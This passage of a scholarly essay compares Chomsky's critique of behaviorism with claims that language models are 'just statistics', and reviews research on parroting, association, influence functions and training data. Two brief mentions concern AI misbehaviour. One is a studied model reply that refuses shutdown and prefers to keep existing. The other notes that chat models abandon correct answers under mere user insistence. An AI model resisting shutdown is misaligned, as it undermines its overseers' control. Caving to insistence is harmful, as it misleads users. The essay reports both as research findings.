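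They also admit that Skinner overstated his case. He gave a behavioral account of a Shakespearean sonnet without setting out the steps between a parent's response to a baby's sounds and the writing of poetry.

### How children learn is a separate question

In the review, Chomsky also denied that adults must carefully shape a child's speech by rewarding each improvement. He pointed out that immigrants' children often learn a second language with amazing speed from other children in the street, while their parents keep making mistakes despite trying hard. He suggested that the abilities behind this may be largely innate.

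The dilemma does not settle how much reinforcement contributes to language learning. Skinner's use of the word could be hopelessly vague even if children do learn mainly from the effects of what they say, and it could be precise even if those effects play only a small part. Chomsky gave reinforcement a significant role, and he wrote that no evidence or known argument supported any specific claim about how much feedback contributes compared with the child's own abilities.

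MacCorquodale's complaint that Chomsky attacked doctrines Skinner did not hold is most convincing here. Much of Chomsky's evidence in this part of the review, including the work on latent learning, counts against Hull's drive-reduction theory of reward. Skinner rejected that theory, as Chomsky mentions in passing. The view that learning to speak requires meticulous training is also closer to what other psychologists had written. Skinner did claim that reinforcement shapes all forms of speech, but he thought a child could often reinforce his own speech by listening to himself.

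If, as this defense holds, reinforcement includes whatever satisfaction a child gets from his own sounds, Skinner no longer needs attentive parents, but he does need a way to tell when the satisfaction has occurred. The harp example shows how he might find one in simple cases. Without one, he escapes Chomsky's argument about learning only by making "reinforcement" an empty term, as Chomsky charged. The complaint that Chomsky attacked the wrong targets also has little bearing on his objections to "stimulus", "control" and "strength", where he quotes Skinner page by page.

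### Why empty terms do not establish an internal grammar

Toward the end of the review, Chomsky proposed that people recognize new sentences because each speaker has internalized a grammar that can generate them. He supported this by arguing that new sentences do not resemble familiar ones in any simple way, which is a separate argument from his charge that Skinner's terms were either false or empty. If a doctor explains a cough by saying that the patient has a tendency to cough, the explanation is empty, but its emptiness doesn't show whether the patient has an infection or an allergy. Likewise, a speaker whose remarks Skinner had explained badly might still have produced them through learned connections that nobody had yet identified.

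One of Skinner's criticisms of mentalistic explanations survives Chomsky's argument. Saying that a person called a painting Dutch because he believed it was Dutch also explains little if the remark is the only evidence for the belief. An internal grammar, like a stimulus or a reinforcer, needs evidence beyond the behavior it is meant to explain. A linguist can provide part of that evidence by writing the rules down and predicting which new strings of words speakers will accept. Even a grammar that passed every such test would describe what speakers can do without showing how they do it, and Chomsky granted that it would not by itself account for their actual behavior.

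## The same charge applied to the word "statistics"

In May 2022, Chomsky compared GPT-3 to a theory in physics that consists of the words "Anything goes". Such a theory fits every law of nature, but also everything impossible. Chomsky made the comparison in a comment to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which Marcus (2022) published in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*. He added that a theory should explain why some things happen and why others do not.

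Anyone who calls a language model "just statistics" faces the same demand. If "statistics" means stored counts of words and phrases, the claim is definite and implies that the model's probabilities follow the counts for familiar phrases and have no basis for new ones. N-gram models work roughly this way, but current language models do not.

The word may instead cover any function that a program learns from data:

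f = A(D)

In f = A(D), D is the training text, A is the training program, and f is the function that turns a prompt into probabilities. Every trained model fits this description. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 first memorized its training pairs and later developed a rule that worked for all the others. It fit the description at both stages, so "statistics" in this sense cannot explain why the network failed on new pairs early in training and succeeded later.

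"Pattern matching" and "association" are just as easy to apply too broadly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses "pattern matching" to describe both people's everyday reasoning and language models' reasoning. That may be right, but if so, calling a model a pattern matcher does not distinguish it from a person.

"Statistics" can mean stored counts, any learned function, or something in between. McCoy and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 does better when the right answer is probable text falls in between, and it predicted which ciphers GPT-4 would get wrong. Whether the charge of emptiness holds therefore depends on what a particular critic means by the word.

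### What "stochastic parrot" has meant

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They define a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" distinguishes newer language models from n-gram models, which usually use five words of context or fewer. It notes that the newer models produce text that seems coherent over several paragraphs, but attributes this impression to readers, saying that "coherence is in fact in the eye of the beholder". It argues that people are so used to looking for a speaker's intentions that they find them in text that has none. This might explain why a vague essay seems thoughtful, but not why a computer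 program written by a model runs correctly, since the computer does not look for intentions.

The paper also makes a more testable claim. Models such as Google's BERT had recently scored highly on tests of language understanding, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues attributed this to "spurious cues" in the tests. If "not" appears more often in the right answers than in the wrong ones, for example, a model can score well by choosing answers that contain "not", and its score should fall once researchers remove the cue. This version of the charge specifies which statistics the model uses and where they will fail. But the evidence for it concerns particular models and tests, so researchers have to check again when a new model does well.

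In interviews, Bender has explained the phrase in broader terms. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) quotes her as saying that the technology is about pattern recognition and reproduces the patterns in its training data. She did not limit what counts as a pattern, so it could be a stock phrase or a rule of arithmetic. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interviewer asked whether the parrot isn't creating something new all the time. Bender replied that the word "stochastic" allows for this, because the model is "parroting things back, but not verbatim". If both copied and new text count as parroting, no output could show the claim is false.

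Later in the same interview, Bender said the phrase means that a model has "no inner life". That is a separate claim, because an animal that learned only by association might have an inner life, and a pocket calculator presumably has none even though it follows exact rules.

Bender also said that when a model's output is true or useful, this is "by chance". Taken literally, this is false of a model that can add, since random guessing would get a three-digit answer right only about once in 900 attempts. She probably meant that a model only ever produces likely text, whether or not it is true. But developers now also train models with programs that check whether answers are correct, so this no longer fully describes how models are trained.

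The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reasoning that models write out as relying heavily on "statistical pattern matching rather than genuine abstraction". This contrast needs a definition of abstraction. The network that learned addition modulo 113 seems to have used statistics to learn an abstraction. It found its rule by adjusting its weights to fit examples, and the rule also covers thousands of pairs outside those examples.

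### Chomsky's essay on ChatGPT

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, contrast the human mind with "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". They hold that machine learning offers only descriptions and predictions, not explanations. In their example, "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity.

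One sentence in the essay combines a narrow and a wide meaning of "statistics" by describing programs like ChatGPT as "unlimited in what they can "learn" (which is to say, memorize)". A program that only memorized would be limited, because it could not answer a question it had not encountered before. If there is no limit to what these programs can learn, they must be doing more than memorizing.

Elsewhere, though, the essay describes a specific mistake. "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that other people cannot reason with John, but Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people. The program would be following the analogy of "John ate", which means that John ate something or other, and would conclude that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other. Chomsky and his co-authors thus give "pattern matching" some content,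 because they name the pattern and the mistake it should cause. Current chat models interpret the sentence correctly, so they are not relying on that analogy alone.

Chomsky and colleagues also claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language is one that children could not acquire naturally. Marcus gives the example of forming questions by reversing the order of the words, which no human language does. Researchers can test the claim by training a model from scratch on each language and measuring how well it learns to predict new text.

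According to *Anything Goes?* (2025), Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that the smallest version of GPT-2 could distinguish English from impossible variants of it. But *Anything Goes?* extended the test to languages from several families and found that how well the models learned a language did not show whether it was real or impossible. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that models learned the altered languages as well as the originals, and sometimes better. A review, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), argues that the impossible languages that proved difficult were simply more complex or random. The hardest consisted of randomly shuffled words.

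Most of this evidence supports Chomsky. It counts against language models as theories of how children learn to speak, which was also his concern in 2022. But it doesn't show that the models work by matching patterns. A program that reasoned out each language's rules might also find possible and impossible languages equally easy to learn.

The essay also states the point more broadly, describing the programs as "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that this is trivially true if it means only that a model can learn to use an impossible concept when its training data contain one. People can do the same.

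### Association as a step that reasons cannot change

A definition of "association" can avoid the charge of emptiness if it specifies what would show that a step is not associative. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) propose such a definition in *How LLMs Might Think*, a response to the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argued in 2024 that language models do not think. Stoljar and Zhang hold that anything that thinks is rational, meaning that most of its inferences are correct, and that language models would not be rational even if they did think. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that drawing bad inferences is still thinking. They also suggest that a model might think by association alone, without drawing any inferences.

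They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. Afterward, the smell of lutefisk makes them feel sick. They then learn that the fish had been poisoned, which gives them a good reason not to blame lutefisk, but the smell still sickens them.

Psychologists know of two ways to weaken such a link. In extinction, one item repeatedly appears without the other, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food follows. In counterconditioning, the item comes with something of the opposite value, as when a dog that likes to leave the yard gets a shock each time it tries. Gottlieb and colleagues count a mental step as associative if only these methods can directly change it and reasons cannot. Their argument then runs as follows:

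1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a mental step, and reasons cannot, the step is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's mental steps, and reasons cannot.
3. So if a language model has mental steps, they are probably associative.

They do not argue that language models have mental steps, and they assume for the sake of argument that the models represent the world.

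Gottlieb and colleagues defend the second premise by going through the ways people change what a model does. One way is to train it on more text. A model trained only on Chomsky's sentence about green ideas will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it gradually stops doing so. Another way is to train the model on human ratings. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it. Gottlieb and colleagues classify the first change as extinction and the second as counterconditioning.

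Developers can also change settings such as temperature, which controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. They do not count this as a direct change, because it affects everything the model produces without targeting any particular step.

The remaining way is to chat with the model, which they admit looks least like conditioning. Given a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can pair 4 with 9, as if it had worked out that y = 2x + 1. But they deny that a user's message can change the model's steps by giving it a reason. They argue that a reason can change someone's mind only if the person believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which stay fixed during a chat. A user's message therefore cannot become a belief, so it cannot be the model's reason for revising an answer.

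They also consider whether a message might work as a reason by directing the model's attention. They reply that we can call attention rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, so this suggestion assumes that the model makes inferences.

### When a model corrects its answer

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398. A user points out that 17 × 4 is 68, not 58, and the model changes its answer to 408. Extinction normally takes many presentations, and counterconditioning requires some reward or penalty, but this correction took a single message with no reward or penalty. If a person's nausea disappeared as soon as they heard about the poison, it would not be a purely associative reaction by Gottlieb and colleagues' definition.

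This is a problem for the second premise even if the user's message is not a reason for the model. According to that premise, only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a model's steps, so it is false if chatting can also change them. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore have to maintain that chatting does not really change the model's steps.

The fixed weights lend this some support, since the model may well answer 398 again in a new chat. One could say that the original step is intact and that the user has only given the model a different prompt, which leads to a different step.

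But a person with severe amnesia can accept a correction, finish the calculation and forget the conversation minutes later. We would still say she changed her answer because of the correction. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. A model could hold a passing judgment in its activity instead of its weights. The Othello model kept its record of the current board in its activity, and when researchers altered that record, the predicted moves changed while the weights stayed the same.

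Their argument about beliefs would also exclude every correction a model could make in a chat. However good the user's reason and however sensible the model's response, they could say that the reason changed nothing because the weights are fixed. The definition has content, but defending the second premise this way removes much of it, because the conclusion then depends on where a model stores information instead of how it responds to reasons.

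A corrected answer is not enough to show that a model responds to reasons, however. The model may simply have learned that an apology and a different answer tend to follow an objection. Chat models do sometimes give up a correct answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong. A better test would compare good objections with bad ones that are worded just as confidently:

sensitivity to reasons = P(revises after a good objection) − P(revises after a bad objection)

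If a model revised its answer after 90 percent of good objections and 85 percent of bad ones, a habit of giving in would explain most of its revisions. If the figures were 90 and 10 percent, such a habit could not explain them, and the model would have to be doing something that depends on whether the objection is correct.

Some informal evidence suggests that models can tell good arguments from bad ones. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) writes that when a model produces a promising argument, he gives it to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as proof, but he finds that their objections often save him time. This would be surprising if the models objected at random, although he has not measured how often they are right.

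Gottlieb and colleagues' account fits better with how models respond to training. If a model's steps were inferences, training it on a fact should also change its answers to questions about what follows from that fact. The reversal curse shows that it often doesn't, although models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. So the evidence for association comes from training and the best evidence against it comes from chats, and anyone who claims that all of a model's steps are associative has to explain both.

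### Claims about meaning instead of ability

Many people who call language models parrots could reply that none of this matters, because their claim is about meaning, not what the models can do. Bender (2024), in slides for a talk to linguists, gives the working definitions she and Koller used. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning is a relationship between form and something outside language. On these definitions, a system that has processed only text has had access to just one side of the relationship.

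Bender's version of the claim is not empty, even though no test of ability bears on it. She holds that a model's words lack meaning because of how the model got them. A banknote is likewise counterfeit because of where it came from, even if its paper and ink exactly match a real note's. Someone can dispute Bender's view by arguing about what meaning requires, but a higher test score would not refute it.

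In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender recalls a thought experiment she devised with Koller. An intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two people send each other. It has access only to the form of the messages, so it learns only patterns in form. The example assumes that the octopus is intelligent, so it isn't meant to show that a system without meaning must be stupid.

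But if no test score could refute a claim, the claim can't be used to predict test scores. Bender and Koller also used the octopus to make a prediction about ability. They argued that the octopus would be no help to an islander who was facing an angry bear and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks. A chat model's answer to such a question can count for or against that prediction.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues moved between the two kinds of claim in a similar way in their 2021 paper. They wrote that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They argued that it could not have been, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This may be a good argument about communicative intent, but it is a poor one about models of the world, because a network can build something during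 training that does not appear in its data. The Othello model, for example, developed its record of the board from lists of moves alone.

### When "understands" only restates a score

People who credit language models with understanding can also say very little. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are "credulous dolts unable to distinguish competent language use from mere parroting". It also points out that language models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a program and a person and tries to tell which is which. If using language just means holding conversations like these, the models clearly do it. But then saying that they have learned to use language doesn't explain why they pass the test, because it only repeats the result.

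In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a list, as Millière and Buckner recount. A large team has written the list in advance, with a good reply to anything a judge might ask. The machine would pass the Turing test, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. If "understands" is to explain a score, it has to mean something about how the system arrives at its answers, and that meaning has to exclude Block's machine.

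In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead compares AI with people, discussing why it does not "think" or "reason" as they do and how to measure it better. The comparison is meaningful once someone specifies a difference and a test that would reveal it.

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) tested a claim about understanding with questions that have right answers. Given the sentence "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Google's Gemini answered that it could not tell whether John had read to Franck without information such as what John was reading. This error is good evidence that the model did not understand the sentence. For the test to be fair, a correct answer from a later model should count as evidence of understanding.

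"Proves" is an ability word that already has a precise meaning. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that David Hilbert stated about a century ago. A proof is a sequence of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of two earlier statements, such as "A" and "if A, then B". A computer can check each line, so people can agree that a model has proved a theorem even if they disagree about whether it understands the proof.

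"Statistics" and "reasoning" do not have agreed definitions like this, but a speaker can still make them specific. Someone who says "statistics" should name the regularities in the training text that the model relies on and say where they will lead it to a wrong answer. Someone who says "reasoning" should name the premises that the answer depends on. Changing a premise should then change the answer in the way logic requires, and changing an irrelevant detail should not affect it.

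In a well-known puzzle, for example, a farmer needs seven crossings to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them. If he has only the goat, he needs one crossing. A model that relies on the familiar text should still propose several crossings, while a model that reasons from the premises should propose one. Anyone who attributes a correct answer to a learned pattern for altered puzzles should say which altered puzzles the pattern does not cover, and anyone who dismisses a wrong answer as a lapse in a model that can reason should say when such lapses will happen.

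## What is known about a language model that was not known about a speaker

Behaviorism's fall usually serves as a warning against explaining language by association. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, draws the opposite lesson. Behaviorism's critics could observe what people said but not the mechanism behind it, so they had to show that inner processes were necessary to explain the behavior. With a language model, Roitblat argues, we already know a mechanism that is sufficient:

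1. A language model contains only relations between stimuli (the preceding words) and responses (the words that follow), aggregated over many examples.
2. We know this because people designed and trained it that way.
3. These relations are enough to produce its fluent language.
4. So anyone who claims that it also reasons or understands needs extraordinary evidence.

Roitblat is right that a good score alone cannot justify a claim about reasoning, since someone could pass the bar exam by memorizing the answers.

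### From a model's construction to what it learned

Knowing how people built a model does not show that it contains only links between contexts and words. Nanda and colleagues designed and trained a small network to do addition modulo 113, but they had to examine its internals to find out how it added.

The fact that a model's weights are sufficient to produce its text doesn't show that the model is "just statistics," because the weights would be sufficient even if they encoded a rule. Few people conclude that humans don't reason, even though nerve cells that excite and inhibit one another may be sufficient to produce everything a person says.

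Roitblat makes a more definite claim in a later essay, *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*: "Each context-token association has to be learned independently." He allows that a model can generalize to similar contexts, because it stores them in compressed form. This claim is testable, and Yetman describes two experiments that count against it. In one, researchers trained an Othello model on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. The model still made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99 percent for a model trained without that gap.

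In the other experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical color codes with names, then asked it to name colors from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. They then shifted all the codes systematically, so that the pairs no longer matched those in ordinary text but the colors kept their relations to one another. The model did about as well, at 36 percent. When they scrambled the codes at random, its score fell to 13 percent.

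A reader commenting on Roitblat's later essay offered a less formal counterexample. The reader asked Google's Gemini Flash whether "Blood Moon" would still be a good name for the moon during an eclipse if blood were blue and the atmosphere scattered red light more than blue, the reverse of what it does. The model correctly answered that it would, since both the moon and blood would be blue. The reader admitted that someone might have written down this question and its answer before, which nobody can rule out without the training data.

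### Stimulus, reinforcement and history

Chomsky objected that Skinner identified the stimulus for a remark, such as "Dutch" said of a painting, only after hearing the remark. A language model's entire input is a list of tokens that exists before the response, so the stimulus doesn't have to be inferred afterward. But a long prompt has many features, and someone who picks one after reading the answer, and says it explains the answer, is still doing what Skinner did. An experimenter can test that explanation by changing one word of the prompt and running the same model again, as often as she likes, whereas a person who has commented on a painting can't be returned to the state they were in before they saw it.

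Skinner's basic measure, the probability of a response at a given moment, is also available for a language model. Skinner had to estimate it from indirect signs, but a model computes it for every possible next token. These probabilities don't directly show how likely the model is to make a particular point. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, and the same point might have thousands of other wordings. To measure how strongly a model tends to make that point, someone has to decide which wordings mean the same thing, and Skinner's theory had no good way to do that.

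Reinforcement also has an exact meaning. Roitblat writes that a model produces "Mozart" after a description of a Mozart symphony because training has reinforced this response. This means that the training program adjusted the weights to make "Mozart" more probable after such a description. The explanation isn't circular, because the program calculates the error before it changes the weights.

Next-token training differs from the conditioning of Skinner's rats. A rat has to press the bar before food can strengthen pressing, while the training program raises the probability of whatever word comes next in the text, even one the model would almost never have produced. Only the later training, in which the model's own answers are graded, works like the rat's. In both stages, each step changes so many weights that we could not work out from a complete record of the changes what the model had learned.

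The largest difference is in what is known about the learning history. Nobody has a record of everything a person has heard. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's training data as "fully observed and controllable". This holds for researchers who train their own models, but companies often keep their data private. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are an exception. Outsiders can search all the training data for one of them, which consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

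### Tracing outputs to the training text

The simplest way to connect an output with its history is to look for the same words in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models in about four and a half seconds per answer. It finds every passage of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows the documents they occur in. A story in the style of Tolkien shared the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" with a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. When a model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the line of its working that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 also appeared in the training data.

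Such searches find text reliably. A similar tool in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found the source document for 357 of 360 test passages. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. Anyone who does that calculation correctly in standard notation will write the same line, and the match does not explain why the model chose that calculation for that problem.

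To find out whether a document caused an output, one could train the model again without the document and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for each of a few billion documents, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model with an influence function:

influence of d on q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹g_d

Here d is a training document and q is an output. The term g_d is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which training on d moves the weights. Similarly, g_q gives the direction that would make q more probable. H⁻¹ adjusts for how much each change would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. The influence is high when training on d moves the weights in directions that also make q more probable.

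Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In one test, the output was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to a shutdown and saying it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages mainly shared words with this reply, such as one about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

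Grosse and colleagues concluded that this kind of role-playing comes from imitation, not sophisticated planning. This explains the reply by past exposure, but the passages resemble the reply in theme, so links between particular words are not enough to explain it. They also found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. This fits the one-way links that would explain the reversal curse.

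In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions. For the model with 7 billion weights, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the mathematical ones. For the model with 35 billion weights, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Absence from the collection does not fully explain the low figures for mathematics, because lower-ranked documents contained steps of the solution for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions.

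Documents that explained a method often ranked near the top instead. For all 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line through two points, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for calculating it. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

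These results are evidence against a table of stored answers, but they are weaker evidence about what the models use instead. A model trained on many examples of a method could learn one general procedure, or thousands of narrow rules like those Llama 3 uses for arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only a sample of the training data, so the models might still have relied on stored answers from rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely for problems as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, especially because the highest-ranked documents were so relevant.

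### Training again without the text

Influence scores are often poor estimates. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they "consistently perform poorly in most settings", partly because a change in the weights need not produce a corresponding change in behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data. Grosse and colleagues expected their method to miss large reorganizations inside a network, such as the small network's switch from memorizing sums to using a rule.

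The better check is to remove the text and train again. Dai and colleagues did this with small models for 15 points of English grammar, such as the choice between "themselves" and "itself". For each point, they set aside sentences that contained the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the training text, and trained new models from scratch. For all 15 points, accuracy fell more than it did after they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was 12 percentage points.

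The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they were typically 4.7 times as likely to meet the structural conditions Dai and colleagues used to define the construction. Removing sentences chosen for their vocabulary reduced performance less. The models had therefore learned partly from sentences with a similar structure, whatever words they contained. The largest drops were generally on points the models had barely learned, so a firmly learned rule may depend less on any one set of sentences.

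Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed direct evidence instead. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that part was very common. The first model learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The second failed on 261 of these but got the other 400 or so right.

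Random guessing cannot explain this, because the model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings, usually among dozens of candidates. It may have inferred some answers from other clues, as a person might guess someone's nationality from a surname. The filter could also have missed sentences that used unfamiliar names for the same things. But unless the filter missed many such sentences, the model did not need a sentence stating each fact to get it right.

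Sindlinger and colleagues also used their two models to check influence functions. On average, the scores favored the relevant sentences. But at most 35 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both of its parts, so a high score is not good evidence that the model learned the fact from that sentence.

### What would refute an explanation by past exposure

Roitblat asked ChatGPT whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead, and it replied that they weigh the same. He attributed the mistake to a familiar riddle in which both weigh a pound. Google returned 4,750 results for one wording of that riddle and 1,240 for another. It returned only one for his question, a page posted after ChatGPT's training.

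This is a good explanation of its kind because Roitblat names both the text and the mistake it should cause. Search results are only a rough guide to the training data, but with an open model someone could test the explanation directly by training one version with the riddle and another without it. The result would support Roitblat if only the first version made the mistake, but he would be wrong about the cause if both made it equally often.

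A defender could still reply that some other text must have been responsible. This reply is always available, because everything a model can do depends on its training data in some way, and it is as empty as Skinner's appeal to subtle properties of a painting. To give it content, the defender has to name the text and predict the effect of removing it before anyone trains a model without it.

A successful prediction would not show that the model only associates. A student who learned about slopes from a textbook would also do worse if she had never read it, however well she now reasons. It matters more which text makes the difference. If removing the worked answers to particular problems makes the model fail only on those problems, it probably stored the answers. If removing explanations of the method makes it worse at new problems too, it learned something more general.

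The computation that retraining requires is a serious obstacle. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 hours of processor time to retrain models with 67 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 2 model has. The training history of the most capable models may be recorded, but nobody is likely to retrain them many times with different parts of it left out.

### Checking claims about inner states

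Probes and interventions provide evidence about a language model's inner states that is separate from the behavior those states are supposed to explain. This answers Skinner's objection to inner states such as expectations. Tolman had no comparable methods for studying rats, although later researchers could record from a rat's hippocampus or inactivate it.

According to Yetman, this evidence should show that an internal state meets four conditions for representing something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it helps the system behave reliably when conditions vary, and the state plays a causal part in that behavior. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the printer's ink as well as about the streets. A driver uses only the information about the streets, so for her the map does not represent the ink.

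Probes test whether an internal state carries information, and interventions test whether that state affects what the model does. When Beckmann and colleagues replaced the taxi model's record of its position, the model's next turn usually changed to match the new record. Someone who calls the record a mere association has to explain that result.

These methods have limits. A probe finds only what researchers think to look for, and it may fail because they described the feature wrongly, as with the first linear probes of the Othello model. An intervention can push a network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, where its reaction may be misleading. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that other changes of the same size do not have the same effect. Both methods require access to the model's internal activity, and some of the clearest results come from small models trained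 on a single kind of data.

### Speech that no stimulus controls

Chomsky had a further reason to reject stimulus control, which *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) applies to language models. In 1637, Descartes wrote that one could imagine a machine that uttered words when something acted on it, but not one that arranged words in varied ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said. Chomsky later identified three features of ordinary speech in this passage and related writings: it is unbounded, since speakers can always produce new sentences; it is appropriate to the situation; and it is free of stimulus control, since the situation may prompt a remark but does not cause it. He thought this combination might lie beyond scientific explanation, so he studied the system that makes it possible instead of trying to predict what people will say.

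Carchidi argues that language models do not combine independence from prompting, endless novelty and appropriateness. A model produces a likely continuation whenever it receives an input, and it declines to respond or starts a conversation only if someone has set it up to do so. He grants that it can produce endless new strings of words, but doubts that these express thoughts. Its replies are appropriate only in the sense that developers trained it to give answers people find useful and acceptable.

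His point about starting conversations describes how people usually deploy these models. The rest of the argument about control is less clear, because "control" can mean either that something determines the probabilities of a response or that an observer can predict the response from the circumstances. A model's input and weights do determine its probabilities. But Chomsky's evidence against Skinner was that nobody can predict a remark from the speaker's surroundings, and nobody can reliably predict a chat model's answer by reading the prompt either. Predicting it requires running the model or examining its weights.

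Language models may seem more predictable than speakers partly because we know more about them. If someone could copy a speaker's brain and replay a conversation, her remarks might or might not be just as predictable. Carchidi holds that the difference is real, and that models are "impelled to act in certain ways, but never inclined". Knowing a model's weights supports the claim that it is impelled, but nobody knows enough about speakers to compare them with models.

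The argument about appropriateness is weaker. Parents also correct children who say rude or irrelevant things, so training toward acceptable replies cannot by itself disqualify a speaker. Carchidi admits that looking for this kind of creativity in a machine is "nearly self-defeating" as long as people have to prompt it or direct its output. If so, a conversation with a chat model could hardly show that the model has this creativity or that it lacks it.

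## Whether behaviorism was refuted, and whether language models revive it

Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book is usually credited with ending behaviorism. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, calls it "almost a creation myth in cognitive science". Behaviorism's fall is a useful warning about similar accounts of language models only if psychologists abandoned it for good reasons, rather than mostly following a change in fashion.

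### When psychologists stopped citing behaviorists

Historians can check part of this story by counting citations. In *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020) analyzed 119,278 psychology papers from 1920 to 1970. For each decade, they took the 200 or so most-cited authors and grouped those who were often cited together. Behaviorists such as Hull, Tolman and Skinner never made up more than 28 percent of these authors. In every decade, more of them worked on testing intelligence and personality.

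Behaviorism did not collapse after Chomsky's review. Behaviorists made up 27 percent of the most-cited authors in the 1950s and 28 percent in the 1960s. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues tracked citations in 332,498 articles up to 1990 and found that behaviorism peaked around 1960. In most of their samples, it received 20 to 23 percent of citations in the late 1960s and 5 to 9 percent by the late 1980s. Cognitive psychologists had formed a separate group by 1965, but for about a decade they gained ground mainly at the expense of psychoanalysis and mental testing.

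These counts are a rough measure of support. A psychologist who cites Hull to attack him still adds to Hull's total, and the behaviorist groups included some of behaviorism's opponents. Citations also lag behind changes of opinion, though a lag of a few years cannot explain a decline that came mostly after 1975. The review may have worked slowly, by influencing students. By the late 1970s, almost two-thirds of the most-cited cognitive psychologists had trained after the Second World War, compared with half of the most-cited behaviorists.

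Some historians therefore doubt that there was a revolution. Hobbs and Burman (2009) debated the question in *Looking back*, where Hobbs argued that behaviorism never dominated psychology in the way the word "revolution" implies. But a refuted theory can keep its followers for a long time, so the citation counts do not show whether behaviorism was wrong.

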